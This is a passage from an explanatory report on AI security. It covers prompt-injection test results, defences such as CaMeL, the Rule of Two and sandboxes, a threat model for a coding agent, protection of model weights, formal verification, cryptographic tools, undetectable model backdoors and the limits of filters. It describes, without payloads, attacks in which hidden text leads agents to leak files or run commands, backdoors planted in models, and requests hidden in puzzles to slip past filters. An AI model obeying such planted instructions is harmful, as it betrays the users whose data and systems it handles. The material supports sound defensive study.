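OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the user's own message. That figure is a poor guide to how the model handles other attackers. When Gray Swan tested the same model with indirect injections devised by people, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed averaged 27.0% across scenarios. For the next model, GPT-6 Astra, that average was 8.5%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). On OpenAI's own indirect tests, the failure rate per attempt fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

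Attacks on Anthropic's models succeeded even less often on Gray Swan's benchmark, although the two companies' models may not have faced the same selection of attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of thumb for zero successes, that is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, if the scenarios are typical of what attackers would try.

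The progress is real, but results from replayed attacks probably overstate it. Astra was tested on 1,810 attacks from competitions held in early 2026, before its release, so nobody had designed them to beat it. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, whereas none of the successful attacks on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. If most of the attacks in a replayed set were developed against weaker models, a strong new model will score well without having been tested on strong attacks. New competition rounds are a better test. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan had held rounds through August 2026 and was also offering prizes for successful attacks on agents in commercial use.

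The setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the email assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts in Irarrázaval's experiment. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of targets had been compromised by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%, so some targets must have been much harder to compromise than others. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

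Because results vary so much by setting, a developer's summary can mislead even when every number in it is correct. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark and scored between two earlier Claude models on coding and computer-use safety tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objected that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that Anthropic had reported this quietly under a reassuring headline. Both accounts can be true, because a model can set a record on one benchmark and get worse on another.

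### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, extends Willison's idea of separating the model that can take actions from text that strangers write. It doesn't require the model to recognise an attack. Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Send the report to the address in this note." The note comes from a supplier, and someone has hidden a line in it telling AI assistants to send the payroll file too.

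1. A planning model receives the user's request but not the note. It writes a short program: open the note, find the email address, open the report, send the report to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It opens the note and labels the text with where it came from and who may read it.
3. A separate model reads the note and returns an email address. This model has no tools. If the hidden line fools it, the worst it can do is return the wrong address.
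4. The interpreter labels the address as coming from the supplier's note. It then opens the report, which carries its own label listing who may read it.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks both labels against a policy that someone wrote in advance. If the policy allows this report to go to this address, the interpreter sends it. Otherwise it refuses or asks the user.

The payroll file is safe because no line of the program sends it, and the planning model finished writing the program before anything opened the note. The labels attached to the data are a version of the capabilities that Hardy proposed after the compiler incident.

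The address is a harder problem because the user did ask for the one in the note. A policy that rejects every address from an outsider would block this honest request, and a policy that accepts them all would let a fraudulent supplier redirect the report. CaMeL is no better than other assistants at distinguishing a real supplier from a fraudster, but it stops before sending the report and keeps a record of where the address came from, so a fixed rule or the user can decide whether to send it.

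*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises CaMeL's results on AgentDojo. Using OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and no injection of the kind it covers succeeded. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive to run, and developers have to rewrite an existing agent to use it.

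This design doesn't suit requests such as "do whatever the note asks", because the system can't write the plan without reading the note. *AgentArmor* (2025) identifies this as a general weakness of systems that separate planning from execution. The labels also have to be right from the start. Most such systems trust whatever the user types, so if a user pastes in a stranger's text, the system gives it the same authority as the user's own words.

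Information can also leak without any labelled data leaving the system. Suppose a program sends a routine message only if a private file contains a certain name. Anyone who sees the message arrive learns that the name is in the file, even if the message doesn't mention it. The paper that introduced CaMeL demonstrated leaks of this general type, known as side channels, in CaMeL itself.

Narisetty and colleagues raise a more basic objection: CaMeL and similar systems have been tested mostly against fixed attacks, as were the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. They ran a small adaptive test on Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permitted actions. Progent cut the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get around it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This result is encouraging but limited, because they used a single attack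 template and a small open-weight model. There is still good reason to expect such systems to hold up better than detectors, because an attacker who fools the model inside CaMeL must also find a harmful action that the policy allows, whereas fooling a detector is enough on its own.

### The Rule of Two and sandboxes

A company that can't rebuild its agent can still limit which risky properties it has at once. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. If the agent needs all three, a person must approve its actions, or there must be an equally reliable check.

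The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property also covers changes such as deleting a file or making a payment. Meta applies it to an email assistant that could forward a user's private mail to an attacker. The developer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, give it no real private data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Each restriction stops the attack at a different stage but makes the assistant less useful.

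Hackers used Meta's own support bot to take over Instagram accounts. The bot seems to have had all three properties, although Meta had published the rule about seven months before reports of the attacks.

Human approval is the weakest part of the rule. Meta concedes that a user may confirm a warning without reading it, and someone who approves fifty harmless actions a day will probably approve a harmful one too. The agent's report may not alert the user either, since the successful attacks in Gray Swan's competition usually left no trace in the final reply.

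A sandbox is a closed environment in which a program can reach only the files and network addresses that its owner has allowed. It applies the principle of least privilege and doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Meta suggests running a web research agent in a browser that isn't logged in to any of the user's accounts. A hostile page could still mislead the agent, but there would be little to steal. For a travel assistant that holds private data, Meta would restrict web requests to addresses from trusted sources and forbid addresses that the agent constructs itself. OpenAI also uses sandboxes when its models run code.

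The owner of a sandbox has to find every way out of it, including less obvious ones such as the links Claude could follow and the cache that Cline's two jobs shared.

### Can anyone fix the flaw in the model itself?

The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argues in its brief *Friendly Fire* that nobody can protect such systems from hostile instructions. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf used AI agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to check an unfamiliar code library for security flaws, a use the industry often advertises. Text planted in the library caused an agent to run an attacker's commands on the user's computer, despite the agents' existing protections. The institute attributes this to the design of language models, which cannot distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions. It advises organisations not to use AI agents in cyber defence, national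 security or critical infrastructure.

OpenAI describes several overlapping protections: safety training, monitors that look for attacks, sandboxes, requests for confirmation, and rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses. But in the 2025 document it calls resistance to such attacks a "hard, open problem", and Narisetty and colleagues quote a later statement in which OpenAI says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. The two sides therefore mostly agree that the model remains vulnerable, though they disagree about whether the reduced risk is low enough, and for which jobs.

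Milanov and Khlaaf demonstrated one working attack, which proves that the protections failed in a realistic use. It doesn't establish how often attacks would succeed or that every future model will be vulnerable. AI Now bases its claim that the flaw is permanent on an argument about how models handle text. Evidence on current models supports that argument. In measurements cited by Narisetty and colleagues, neither prompting nor further training reliably made models separate instructions from data.

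OpenAI's figures show that training can greatly reduce the risk without such a separation, from 27.0% to 8.5% between one model and the next. But 8.5% within 15 attempts is still far too high for a system that controls a power station, and a government's hackers would make more than 15 attempts. The same rate might be tolerable for a shopping assistant that asks before it pays.

Protections in the surrounding software don't depend on fixing the model, and OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) devotes much of its emphasis to them. It advises security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for and to restrict it to permitted tasks, because a valid password doesn't establish what the agent is allowed to do. AI Now doubts that such limits can fully solve the problem, and its example, code review, is a hard case. An agent looking for flaws has to decide what to examine and run next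 based on what it has just read, so it can't follow a plan written in advance, which CaMeL requires. A disposable sandbox with no passwords or network access would contain the attacker's commands, but the planted text could still lead the agent to report that the library is safe, and the company might then install it on its real machines.

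## Which cybersecurity skills reduce these risks?

Before language models existed, security teams had most of the skills needed to protect AI systems. No single skill removes all of the risks.

| Risk | Skill | What the practitioner produces | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team guards the wrong things | Threat modelling | A list of assets, attackers, entry points and controls | Attacks that nobody thought of |
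| An intruder or hijacked agent has more access than the task needs | Identity and access control | Accounts and permissions for each person, program and agent | Misuse of permissions the task does need |
| One compromised program opens the way to others | Isolation | Sandboxes and separate networks | Harm through the routes that stay open |
| A library, tool or data set arrives already corrupted | Software supply-chain security | An inventory of components, with checks on suppliers and updates | Attackers who breach a trusted supplier |
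| Someone steals the model | Protection of model weights | Isolated servers, limits on outgoing data, vetted staff | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |
| A defence stops only old attacks | Red teaming | Working attacks, and how often each succeeds | Attacks the team failed to find |
| An intrusion goes unnoticed | Monitoring and incident response | Logs, alerts and a rehearsed plan | Damage that happens before anyone reacts |
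| Attackers exploit a known flaw | Vulnerability repair | Tested patches on every affected machine | Flaws that nobody has reported |
| Testing misses a flaw | Formal verification | A machine-checked proof that software has a stated property | Anything outside that statement |

### Skills that carry over unchanged

Most of CISA's November 2026 advice on defending against attackers who use AI agents also applies to attacks that don't use AI. CISA recommends that organisations take machines off the public internet where they can, install patches promptly, use phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, give each account only the permissions it needs, and divide their networks into segments.

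These measures would have helped the accounting firm whose intruders came in through an unpatched gateway. Installing the patch would have closed that route. If the firm couldn't install it yet, it could have considered disconnecting the gateway, as CISA recommends. The intruders then found an administrator's password, which would have been useless by itself if logging in had also required a physical security key. CISA also recommends that internet-facing devices be able to reach only the internal machines they need, which might have kept the intruders away from the file server.

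Monitoring and incident response change more, because the attacks are faster. CISA advises defenders to watch for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic, and to store logs on a separate system that an intruder can't easily alter. It also recommends deciding in advance who may contain an attack and which actions they may take without asking. Otherwise, a technician who needs a manager's approval to disconnect a server may act too late.

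### Skills that need some machine learning

An access-control specialist can restrict an agent's account in the usual way, but has to understand how agents behave to choose the right limits. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that common login standards such as OAuth assume that one known person or program is acting, and that programs behave predictably. Agents fit neither assumption, and may also pass work to other agents. The brief suggests granting each permission only when a task needs it and revoking it straight afterwards, which is awkward for recurring jobs such as updating a calendar from the inbox every morning.

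Red teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, requires more knowledge of machine learning when the target is an AI system. With ordinary software, a tester can often show that an exploit works, then retest after the patch. A language model's behaviour varies between runs, so the tester has to repeat each attack and report a success rate. The Frontier Model Forum says that many agent security problems still lack standard tests.

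Supply-chain specialists also have to treat training data as a component, because an attacker can plant examples that make the finished model misbehave. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for heavily protected AI laboratories, that all outside data be kept in a separate area until software and people have checked it. They concede that the best available checks are inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

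Official job descriptions have begun to reflect this mixture of skills. The NICE framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses to describe the tasks, knowledge and skills involved in cybersecurity work, has a separate competency area for AI security.

### A threat model for a coding agent

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can do and what they want. Rescorla says writing one is unusually hard for AI systems because so many parties are involved, including the model's provider, the sources of its training data, its users, and outside systems that supply text. Any of them can cause trouble for the others.

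Suppose a company sells appointment software to dentists. Its developers use a coding agent that reads customers' bug reports, edits the source code, downloads libraries and runs tests. The agent's model runs on another company's servers.

The team starts with its assets. The most valuable are the patient records in the dentists' systems and the key for publishing new versions of the software. Anyone with the key could send malicious code to every dentist. The source code and the developers' laptops and passwords matter too.

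The team then considers possible attackers, such as a stranger who files a harmful bug report, a criminal who takes over a popular library, or a dishonest employee who misuses the agent. It also considers accidents, since an agent can delete a database even when no one is attacking.

The team then lists the entry points, with at least one control for each:

| Entry point | What could go wrong | Control |
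|---|---|---|
| Bug report | Hidden text makes the agent run a command | Run the agent in a sandbox with no passwords or patient records |
| Downloaded library | Its code steals files from the machine | Allow downloads only from the company's store of checked versions |
| Connected tool | Its replies contain hostile instructions | Use vetted tools, with read-only access where possible |
| Agent's memory | An instruction planted on Monday takes effect on Friday | Clear the memory after each task |
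| Developer's request | The agent misunderstands and deletes data | Keep backups, and require approval for deletions |
| Model provider | Its staff or intruders read the source code | Choose a trusted provider, or run an open-weight model |

The team can now trace an attack from start to finish. Suppose a stranger files a bug report telling the agent to install a "helper" from an unfamiliar address. If the agent tries, the sandbox blocks the download because the address isn't on the company's list. If the stranger has corrupted a library from an address on the list, the malicious code runs, but there are no passwords for it to steal and nowhere for it to send the source code.

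The code could still add a flaw to the appointment software. The sandbox can't prevent this, because editing the software is the agent's job. The company needs a person to review each change, and should keep the publishing key on a machine the agent can't reach. A tired reviewer may miss a subtle flaw, so the company has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

A threat model fails if it covers too little of the system. For example, a list of the secrets in Cline's bug-sorting job would have looked reassuring but missed the cache that the job shared with the nightly releases. Checklists help teams notice such omissions. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) compiled one for general-purpose AI in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, but warned that it wasn't exhaustive.

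### Protecting model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has a copy of them and the software to run them has the model.

Most of a developer's safeguards against misuse depend on keeping the weights secret. When customers use a hosted model, their requests pass through the developer's servers, where filters can block them and staff can close accounts. A thief can run a stolen copy on other machines, without filters or account checks. The stolen copy keeps the model's trained refusals, but the thief can remove them with further training, which is cheap compared with the original training. Rescorla says the original training can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer can't switch off the stolen copy, and if the thief publishes it, anyone can download it.

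Running a leading model still takes specialised hardware. The theft also matters less if an open-weight model of similar ability already exists.

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels for weights in a 2024 report for RAND, an American research institute. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep out:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional criminals looking for easy targets.
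3. Organised cybercrime groups, and insiders.
4. The most capable state agencies, in their routine operations.
5. The same agencies, in their top-priority operations.

The last two levels differ greatly. For Level 5, Thiergart and colleagues assume an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and knowledge years ahead of published research. Such an attacker can also bribe employees, tamper with hardware or break into a building. The RAND report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

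The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues describes what Level 5 would require. Their task force wants leading laboratories to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, so the draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips. The laboratory's network would have no connection to outside networks. Within it, the weights would be kept in even more isolated "weight enclaves". Each enclave would be in a single building and run only approved software. Nobody could enter the most sensitive areas alone.

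The draft also limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. An intruder could copy them in about 13 minutes over a link of 10 billion bits per second, but would need about three months if the hardware allowed only one million bits per second. The slower link could still carry about 20 answers of a thousand words each every second. Because the limit is physical, it works even if the intruder controls every computer inside the enclave.

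But it also hinders the laboratory's own work. Training one model across several sites requires moving large amounts of data between them, and under the draft, staff would have to use encrypted disks to carry anything above the limit. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make such training impossible. Current chips also fall short. Memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the host computer's processor, and chip makers generally don't promise that their chips will resist attackers with physical access to them.

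There is disagreement about whether a private company could reach Level 5 by itself. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that it couldn't, because only governments can provide counterintelligence and some kinds of secure sites, and because companies have too little reason to pay when much of the benefit goes to the rest of society. Thiergart and colleagues leave the question open for staff vetting and propose what they consider the closest feasible private substitute for a government clearance. The case for government help is strongest in vetting, because a company has few ways to find out whether a foreign intelligence service has recruited one of its engineers.

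Even perfect protection of a model's weights wouldn't protect the methods used to train it. RAND's successor report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), identifies 44 ways to attack these methods and proposes another five security levels. An employee can give away a training method in a short conversation, which limits on network speed can't prevent. The report mainly recommends dividing knowledge so that few people know a whole method. At the two highest levels, this could mean restricting travel, remote work and conversations with colleagues, which would slow research and might drive researchers away.

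### More flaws than people can repair

AI has made finding flaws much faster than fixing them. Once a flaw is found, someone has to confirm that it is real, judge how serious it is, write a patch that breaks nothing else, and get users to install it.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to search 281 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. By 22 May, outside security firms had reviewed only 1,900 of them, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. About 91% of those reviewed were real. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports and made 97 fixes.

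By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629. The share with a known patch had risen from about 6% to 12%, but the number without one had grown from roughly 1,500 to 4,460. Some of these reports were recent, and Anthropic may not hear of every fix. The rate for the remaining candidates may be lower than 91%, because Anthropic sends the most serious ones for review first.

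Anthropic, quoted by CyberScoop, describes the bottleneck as the "human capacity to triage, report, and design and deploy patches". This is good evidence of a shortage in open-source maintenance, but it doesn't show much about whether companies can find people to secure their AI agents. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports without checking them further, and it did so for 1,129 bugs. These maintainers get warnings sooner but have to do more of the checking themselves.

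### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Formal verification can rule out some flaws in advance. Practitioners write an exact statement about a program, then prove it mathematically.

Programmers normally look for crashes by testing, for example with a fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs. But a program that accepts inputs of up to 64 megabytes has more than 10^150,000,000 possible inputs, and a fuzzer that tried a billion every second would cover only about 3 × 10^16 in a year. Programmers can cover all of them by proving facts about the program's steps. For example, a program might read a file into a block of memory one character at a time. If the position where it writes starts inside the block, and no step can move that position outside, the program will never write outside the block, however long the file is.

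Such proofs are too long and detailed for people to check reliably, so a small program called a proof checker does it. Nobody has to trust an AI model that writes a proof, because the checker rejects any invalid step. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) therefore describes proof-writing as one of the best uses for language models. People still have to trust the checker, the statement it checked, and the mathematical description of the computer that runs the program.

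Proving software correct used to take an enormous amount of work. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its 8,700 lines of code needed a 200,000-line proof that took 20 person-years, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs. They turned 239 of the tests into exact statements that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program finishes without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own internal checks. Claude wrote the proofs, and a checker called Rocq accepted them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details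 Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. One was a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML.

A few weeks is impressively short next to 20 person-years, but the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the program does what a detailed specification requires. Most of Claude's proofs show only that a program doesn't fail in certain ways, so a library that always returned the wrong answer could pass. Claude's proof for Linux's zlib compression code is closer to the seL4 result, because it shows that the code follows the published standard.

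The proofs are also limited to versions of the libraries compiled for RISC-V, a type of chip that few ordinary computers use. They assume that the program does one thing at a time, and they don't cover faulty hardware. The chip restriction may not last, because a week after Anthropic's announcement, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, the type of chip in most PCs and servers.

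Mistakes in the specification are harder to remove because the checker can't detect them. Suppose someone specifies a program for sorting names by requiring only that its output be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and a checker will accept the proof. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) examined CLEVER, a test of how well AI can write verified programs, and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 problems.

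In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the scarce skill is now deciding what to prove and how to describe the system. They work for a verification company, which sells that skill, but the CLEVER results support their claim. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) also supports it. That paper covers bugs that break a program's unwritten rules. These bugs seldom cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, if the appointment software shows one dentist another's patients, it may still run normally.

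For the company's coding agent, the best candidates for proof are the ordinary programs around the model, such as the sandbox. A proof that no command can reach an address outside the allowed list would hold even if a stranger had used a bug report to take complete control of the agent. The protection would still depend on the list containing the right addresses.

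## What can cryptography contribute, and where does it stop?

Cryptography is the mathematics of keeping data secret and proving who produced it. Like formal verification, it gives exact guarantees that cover only what their definitions state. Five tools matter most for AI systems:

| Tool | What it does | Who can rely on it | What has to hold | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Shows that a key's holder approved this exact file or message | Anyone with the public key | Forgery is infeasible, and the private key stayed private | Under a millisecond |
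| Homomorphic encryption | Hides data from the server that computes on it | The data's owner | Certain problems about lattices are hard | Minutes, even for a small model |
| Confidential computing | Hides data from the server's operator and identifies the software that is running | A customer who checks the chip's report | The chip maker is honest, and nobody tampered with the hardware | A few per cent |
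| Zero-knowledge proof | Shows that a stated model produced an output | Anyone with the model's public fingerprint | False proofs are infeasible to make | Minutes for a mid-sized model |
| Watermark | Shows that a text probably came from a certain model | Whoever holds the detection key | The key is secret, and the text is long and little changed | Almost nothing |

### Signatures on models, data and requests

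Suppose a developer publishes a model whose weights fill 140 gigabytes.

1. The developer creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other.
2. A hash function condenses the file into 32 bytes. Changing a single weight produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one.
3. The developer's computer combines the private key with the hash to make a signature, which is 64 bytes long in the common Ed25519 scheme.
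4. A user's computer hashes its own copy of the file and checks the result against the signature and the public key.

If the check succeeds, the user has exactly the file that the key's holder signed. Hashing a file this large may take a few minutes, but signing the hash is almost instant. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in 2025. The same method works for training data and for an agent's requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, signs its web requests so that a website can tell it from an impostor.

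A valid signature shows where something came from, but not whether it is safe to use or obey. A developer can sign a model without knowing that someone poisoned its training data. The attacker who stole Cline's publishing credentials could release software in the company's name, and if a signing key had been stored beside those credentials, the attacker could have given the tampered release a valid signature too. A hijacked agent also signs its requests correctly, so a bank that receives a signed payment order knows which agent sent it, but not that a stranger's email told the agent to pay.

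Signing the user's instructions doesn't prevent prompt injection, because the model still processes them in the same stream of text as a stranger's email. Signatures are more useful to the software around the model. For example, a payment tool could reject any account number that the supplier hadn't signed, regardless of the model's output.

### Computing on data that the server cannot read

Some kinds of encryption let a server work on data without decrypting it. A toy version of RSA, a public-key system from 1977, shows how. The data's owner encrypts a number by raising it to the power 3 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33. To decrypt, the owner raises the result to the power 7 and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. Encrypting 2 and 4 gives 8 and 31. A server that sees only 8 and 31 can multiply them to get 248, which leaves a remainder of 17. The owner decrypts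 17 and gets 8, the product of 2 and 4.

Real RSA replaces 33 with a number hundreds of digits long, because anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private exponent, 7. It also adds random padding, which prevents this kind of multiplication. Fully homomorphic encryption, which Craig Gentry first achieved in 2009, allows addition and multiplication on encrypted data, and therefore any computation, including running a language model. A hospital could send encrypted patient notes to an AI company and receive an encrypted summary that only the hospital could read.

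The obstacle to running language models on encrypted data is speed. In *THOR*, Moon, Yoo and colleagues (2024) took about ten minutes to run BERT-base on 128 encrypted tokens using one graphics processor (GPU). Without encryption, the same job takes a fraction of a second. BERT-base dates from 2018 and has roughly 110 million parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

Homomorphic encryption doesn't prove that the server ran the model the provider promised. A hostile instruction in an encrypted email works as well as one in plain text, and the provider's filters can't read it. The encryption would also hide a criminal's requests from the staff who look for misuse.

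Confidential computing is a much faster alternative that relies on hardware. The chip keeps the data encrypted in memory, isolates the program from the machine's operator, and signs a report, called an attestation, of which software it has loaded. The customer checks the attestation before sending anything. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical language-model requests, and almost none for large models.

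But customers have to trust the chip maker, and the protection is weak against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted attestation keys from Intel's system, and anyone with such a key can sign a false report. Confidential computing therefore protects a hospital better against a curious employee or a remote intruder than against a dishonest cloud company.

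### Proving which model answered

Suppose a regulator tests and approves a model, and the company then serves a cheaper one without saying so. A zero-knowledge proof can expose the switch without revealing the approved model's weights. The company first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that binds the company to one set of weights. With each answer, it supplies a proof that those weights produced the answer from the given input. Anyone can check the proof, and forging one should be infeasible.

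In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. That is fast enough for an occasional audit but too slow for every message in a chat service. A company could publish commitments for all its answers and prove only the few that an inspector picks at random. These checks would probably catch a company that cheated often.

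The proof establishes that the approved model gave the answer. If a web page hijacked that model, the proof is still valid.

### The score behind a watermark

A text watermark is a statistical bias that readers don't notice. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens before each new token. It then makes the green ones slightly more likely. A detector with the key repeats the divisions and counts the green tokens.

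If half the vocabulary is green each time, an ordinary text of T tokens should contain about T/2 green ones. The detector computes how far the green count G is from that, in standard deviations:

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

An unwatermarked text of 200 tokens has an expected count of 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. If the detector finds 140 green tokens, z = 40/7.07 ≈ 5.7. About one in 100 million unwatermarked texts would score that high. With an alarm threshold of 4, a university would wrongly flag about three of every 100,000 unwatermarked essays it checked.

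If someone rewrites the text so that half of its tokens are effectively random again, the expected green count falls to 120 and z to 2.8, which is too low for the detector to flag the text. A 50-token message with the original 70% share of green tokens also scores only 2.8. Predictable text is hard to watermark at any length because the model has few alternatives to choose from.

Google has used a more refined watermarking method in Gemini. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) tested it on nearly 20 million responses and found no loss of quality in users' ratings. The watermark helps identify text from a cooperating developer's service. But a criminal who runs an open-weight model can leave the watermark out, so text without one may still be AI-generated.

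A watermark's presence doesn't prove where a text came from either. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) spent less than $50 on queries to learn enough about a watermark to forge it as well as remove it. Better design can make forgery harder, but it cannot always prevent removal. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that an attacker can remove any watermark if they can judge the quality of a text and make small random changes that usually preserve it. The attacker keeps making acceptable changes until the text is effectively a random choice among good answers. Attackers can increasingly use language models both to judge quality and to make the changes.

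### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor in a model is a hidden behaviour that someone with a secret key can trigger. A bank might buy a loan-scoring model that works well, except that its maker can turn any rejection into an approval by slightly changing the application.

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, defined when such a backdoor is undetectable. Let M be a model from honest training and M* one from the malicious process. An auditor runs a test D, which answers 1 for "backdoored" and 0 for "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in a feasible (polynomial) amount of time,

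|Pr[D(M*) = 1] − Pr[D(M) = 1]| is negligible,

meaning that the difference shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the secret key gets longer. If a coin toss decides which model the auditor receives, no affordable test does noticeably better than guessing.

The result is stronger when the auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. In that case, a malicious trainer can add an undetectable backdoor to any model, provided that secure digital signatures exist. The auditor can't find even one input on which the clean and backdoored versions differ. If the auditor can also read all the weights and training data, the proof covers only some simple kinds of network. For one of them, the proof assumes that continuous learning with errors, a problem involving noisy equations, is hard. This is true if standard lattice problems are hard.

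So a clean test result can't certify a model from an untrusted maker, at least for the models the theorem covers. Testing for small harmful changes to the input can't certify it either, because a model with such a backdoor can be indistinguishable from one that resists those changes on every input. An auditor who wants stronger assurance has to supervise the training, including the choice of random numbers.

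Nobody has proved the stronger result for full language models. Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) achieved part of it with backdoors for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. An inspector who has the weights can't feasibly trigger these backdoors, but might still notice something odd.

Two later papers show that a defender sometimes doesn't need to detect a backdoor before using the model. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives methods for removing backdoors without finding them. For example, if the correct answers nearly follow a linear rule, a defender can query the model at random points related to the input and combine its outputs, so that no trigger reaches the model intact. The defender has to know something about the correct answers, though, and nobody has a comparable rule for good replies to email.

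*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) considers a defender who looks for the trigger when it arrives. If the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, defence is possible for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently, but under a strong cryptographic assumption, defence is infeasible for general programs of moderate size.

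Filters also have a proven limit. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) showed, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no filter with substantially less computing power than the model can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. An attacker can defeat such a filter by hiding a request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. The theorem doesn't establish how often real filters fail.

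### HAWK, a scheme that AI broke

All of these guarantees and limits depend on assumptions that certain problems are hard, and AI models have begun to test them.

HAWK was a candidate in a NIST competition for digital signatures that would withstand quantum computers. Its security depended on a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown that anyone who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry of this grid could halve HAWK's bits of security, but they didn't find such a symmetry. NIST advanced HAWK to the third round in May 2026 but asked for a fuller understanding of its "relatively novel security assumptions", as a cryptographer quoted in the forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026).

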